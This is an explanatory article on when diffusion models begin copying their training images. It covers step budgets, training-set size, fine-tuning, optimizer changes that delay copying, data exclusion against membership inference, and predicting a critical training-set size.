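One pilot isn't enough to estimate the exponent, and two of similar size give a poor estimate. Suppose the true exponent is 1, but the developer puts the onset 10 per cent too early in the smaller pilot and 10 per cent too late in the larger one. The forecast onset for 100,000 images is then 75 per cent too late if the pilots use 1,000 and 4,000 images, but only 32 per cent too late if they use 500 and 8,000. Three pilots of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 images would take about 210,000 steps in total to reach their onsets, around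 a tenth of the main run.

The experiments disagree on whether steps or passes set the onset, and the budget depends heavily on the answer if the main run uses a different batch size:

| Batch size in the main run | Onset if steps matter | Onset if passes matter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 million steps | 8 million steps |
| 128 | 2 million steps | 2 million steps |
| 1,024 | 2 million steps | 250,000 steps |

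The smaller number in each row is the safe choice. Using the same batch size throughout avoids the problem, but a batch of 1,024 is larger than the pilot set of 1,000 images, so large batches need a larger pilot set. The learning rate and optimizer should also stay the same.

Pilot runs don't reveal the risk from repeated images. If repetition brings the onset forward in proportion, then after about 20,000 steps, a hundredth of the budget, the model could start to copy an image that occurs 100 times in the training set. Removing duplicates therefore has to come before any such calculation.

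### How many passes do large models make?

Marion and Wu argue that large diffusion models rarely copy because training ends long before copying would begin. They first call this a conjecture and later list it as known, but give no step counts for large models in either place. They did, however, struggle to find a set-up that produced both good images and eventual copying in a run of practical length, which supports the idea.

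One can check it roughly by comparing runs of known length:

| Run | n | Batch | Steps | Steps per image | Passes | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AdamW | 2,000 | 128 | 124,000 | 62 | 7,900 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 16,384 | 128 | 262,144 | 16 | 2,048 | 1% |
| ImageNet subset | 250,000 | 128 | 391,000 | 1.6 | 200 | None in 1,024 samples |
| All of ImageNet | 1.27 million | 128 | 156,000 | 0.12 | 16 | Not reported |
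| Hypothetical large run | 160 million | 2,048 | 1 million | 0.006 | 13 | – |

The ImageNet runs come from *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026), and their step counts are calculated from the paper's training schedule. The last row is an illustration, with n set to the number of images that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives for Stable Diffusion. This run would need 160 times as many steps to match the number of passes in the CIFAR-10 run with 1 per cent copies, and about 2,600 times as many to match its number of steps per image. Language models can be even further from the onset of copying. The text diffusion model that went from jumbled words to coherent passages made a single pass through its data.

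So the claim is plausible for an image that occurs once, whichever measure of training time is right. But it depends on extrapolating from 32 by 32 pixel images across four orders of magnitude in n. Larger networks begin to copy sooner, and a text-to-image model can learn to link one caption to one picture, which the CIFAR-10 models could not. The claim also does not cover images that occur many times in the training set. In the hypothetical run, an image with 100 copies in the training set appears about 1,300 times during training, not far below the 2,048 appearances per image in the CIFAR-10 run that copied. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 duplicates.

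### Fine-tuning on a small collection

A limit on training that hardly matters for a billion images is very restrictive for a few hundred. When Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 8,192 images, their early-stopping checkpoint came after only one step per image.

If one step per image were the right limit for a training set of any size, training on 400 pictures would have to stop after 400 steps. Favero and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 5,000 steps, so on their schedule the model would hardly have changed by then. A shorter warm-up would help the model learn but would also make copying start earlier. There may be no point at which the model has learned enough but has not started copying. For example, if a model needs 1,000 steps to learn an illustrator's style, it would need more than 1,000 pictures to do so without copying under this limit.

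A held-out set also helps little here, because a tenth of 400 pictures is only 40, and a loss averaged over so few is noisy. Counting copies among generated images works better. Generating 25 images for each of the 400 training captions gives 10,000 samples, and using those captions matters because a model may copy only when prompted with them.

None of these stopping rules prevents someone from detecting whether an image was in the training set. Joseph and Hoshen detected nearly all the training images of models fine-tuned for about 20 steps per image. Neither they nor Favero and colleagues tested whether training images could be detected at one step per image.

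### Changing training to delay copying

Instead of stopping earlier, a developer can try to move the onset. The method that Wang, Wang and Cai published in October 2026 starts with Muon, the optimizer that produces good images quickly but also copies early. Once FID reaches a preset target and the next check confirms it, each update becomes a mixture,

$$\text{update} = a\,U_{\text{Muon}} + (1-a)\,c\,U_{\text{momentum}},$$

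where c is a fixed constant that puts the two on the same scale. The weight a starts at 1 and falls at least as fast as an exponential with a time constant of 8,000 steps. If more than 2.5 per cent of the samples at a check are copies, it falls faster. Adding up a over all later steps gives the remaining exposure to Muon, which cannot exceed the equivalent of about 7,000 full Muon steps.

With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the models compared as follows after 60,000 steps:

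| Training method | FID | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 85.4 | 1.3% |
| AdamW | 82.9 | 2.5% |
| Muon throughout | 81.3 | 16.1% |
| Muon, then an abrupt switch to momentum | 81.5 | 2.5% |
| Muon, then a gradual switch | 77.8 | 3.9% |

The gradual switch gives the best images and removes three quarters of Muon's copying, but it still leads to more copying than AdamW or SGD. It suits developers who will accept some copying in return for better images. Those who want as little copying as possible would do better with SGD.

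Muon also makes a step budget harder to set. Wang, Wang and Cai prove that, in an idealised model, limiting exposure to Muon can restore an onset proportional to the training set size, n. In their image models, 5 per cent of samples were copies after 174,000 steps with 2,000 images and after 360,000 steps with 10,000. The number of steps therefore slightly more than doubled for five times the data, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.45. Two sizes are too few for a reliable exponent, but scaling up from the smaller set in proportion to n would have given 872,000 steps.

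In September 2026, Guo and colleagues published a different approach that restricts which images the model trains on at each noise level. They divide the training set into ten parts and train normally for five passes, recording how fast the loss falls for each part at each noise level. A fast fall suggests the model is fitting those images closely. For the rest of training, they leave out three of the ten parts at each noise level, with a preference for those whose loss fell fastest. An image left out at one level is still used at others, so the model can learn from all the data.

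The method aims to hinder membership inference, and it lowers image quality only slightly or even improves it. On CIFAR-10, FID was 17.2 with the method and 18.2 without it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on captioned photographs, FID improved from 31.2 to 26.5. The method modestly weakened the strongest attack, which uses the model's gradients. This attack ranked a training image above an unseen one 65 per cent of the time instead of 68 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Leaving out 90 per cent of the data at each level made attacks much less successful still, but damaged the images.

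Guo and colleagues did not measure when copying begins, and their method might not delay the onset. At any noise level, the model trains on only 70 per cent of the images, so each of those has more weight. Under the proportional law, the model could fit them sooner.

### Predicting copying before training

Pai and colleagues published a way in October 2026 to predict copying from the size of the training set and the network. They start from the idea behind paired models. If training on different data gives nearly the same model, a generated image reveals little about which model produced it. If each model copies, one image gives the answer away. They measure this as the mutual information between a model and its samples, which they compute from differences between scores:

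$$I = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T g(t)^2\;\mathbb{E}\left\|s_{\text{model}}(x,t)-\bar s(x,t)\right\|^2 dt .$$

The function g sets how fast noise enters, and s̄ is the score of the combined output of all the models. In practice, the method trains four models on separately drawn sets, uses two to estimate s̄, and compares the other two with it.

The predicted curve comes from a model that learns only the covariance of n Gaussian examples in d dimensions. When n is below d, the examples have no variation in d − n directions, and these directions reveal the training set. When n is above d, the information about the training set falls as d²/4n. Real images behave like a mixture of many such problems of different sizes, so the transition is gradual. It is centred on a critical training-set size, and Pai and colleagues found that copying stopped just above this size. For networks with 44 million parameters,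 the critical size was 673 images on ImageNet, 1,220 on a set of faces, 1,842 on CIFAR-10 and 1,979 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

To test the predictions, they fitted the curve to networks of up to 44 million parameters and at most 100,000 ImageNet images, then trained networks of 83 million parameters on 250,000 images. The information was within 7 per cent of the prediction and FID within 15 per cent. They predicted no copies and found none in 1,024 samples, which only shows that the copy rate was below about 0.3 per cent.

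The method gives no stopping time, because its formula does not include training length. The critical size may depend on training length, though. All the runs with up to about 6,500 images lasted 10,000 steps, and the largest network on ImageNet had a critical size of 836 images, which works out to 12 steps per image. This is close to the result for the CIFAR-10 models of Favero and colleagues, which began to copy before 16 steps per image. The critical size on ImageNet also grew in proportion to network width, as it would if the number of steps before copying began were proportional to the training set size divided by the width. The 250,000-image run stopped at 1.6 steps per image, so the proportional law predicts no copies there either.

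Training the same networks ten times as long on 2,000 to 8,000 images would show whether limited capacity or limited training time sets the critical size. The critical size should stay the same if capacity is the limit, but rise up to tenfold if time is. If time is the limit, a developer who trains for longer than Pai and colleagues did could see copies from a training set that their formula classes as safe.
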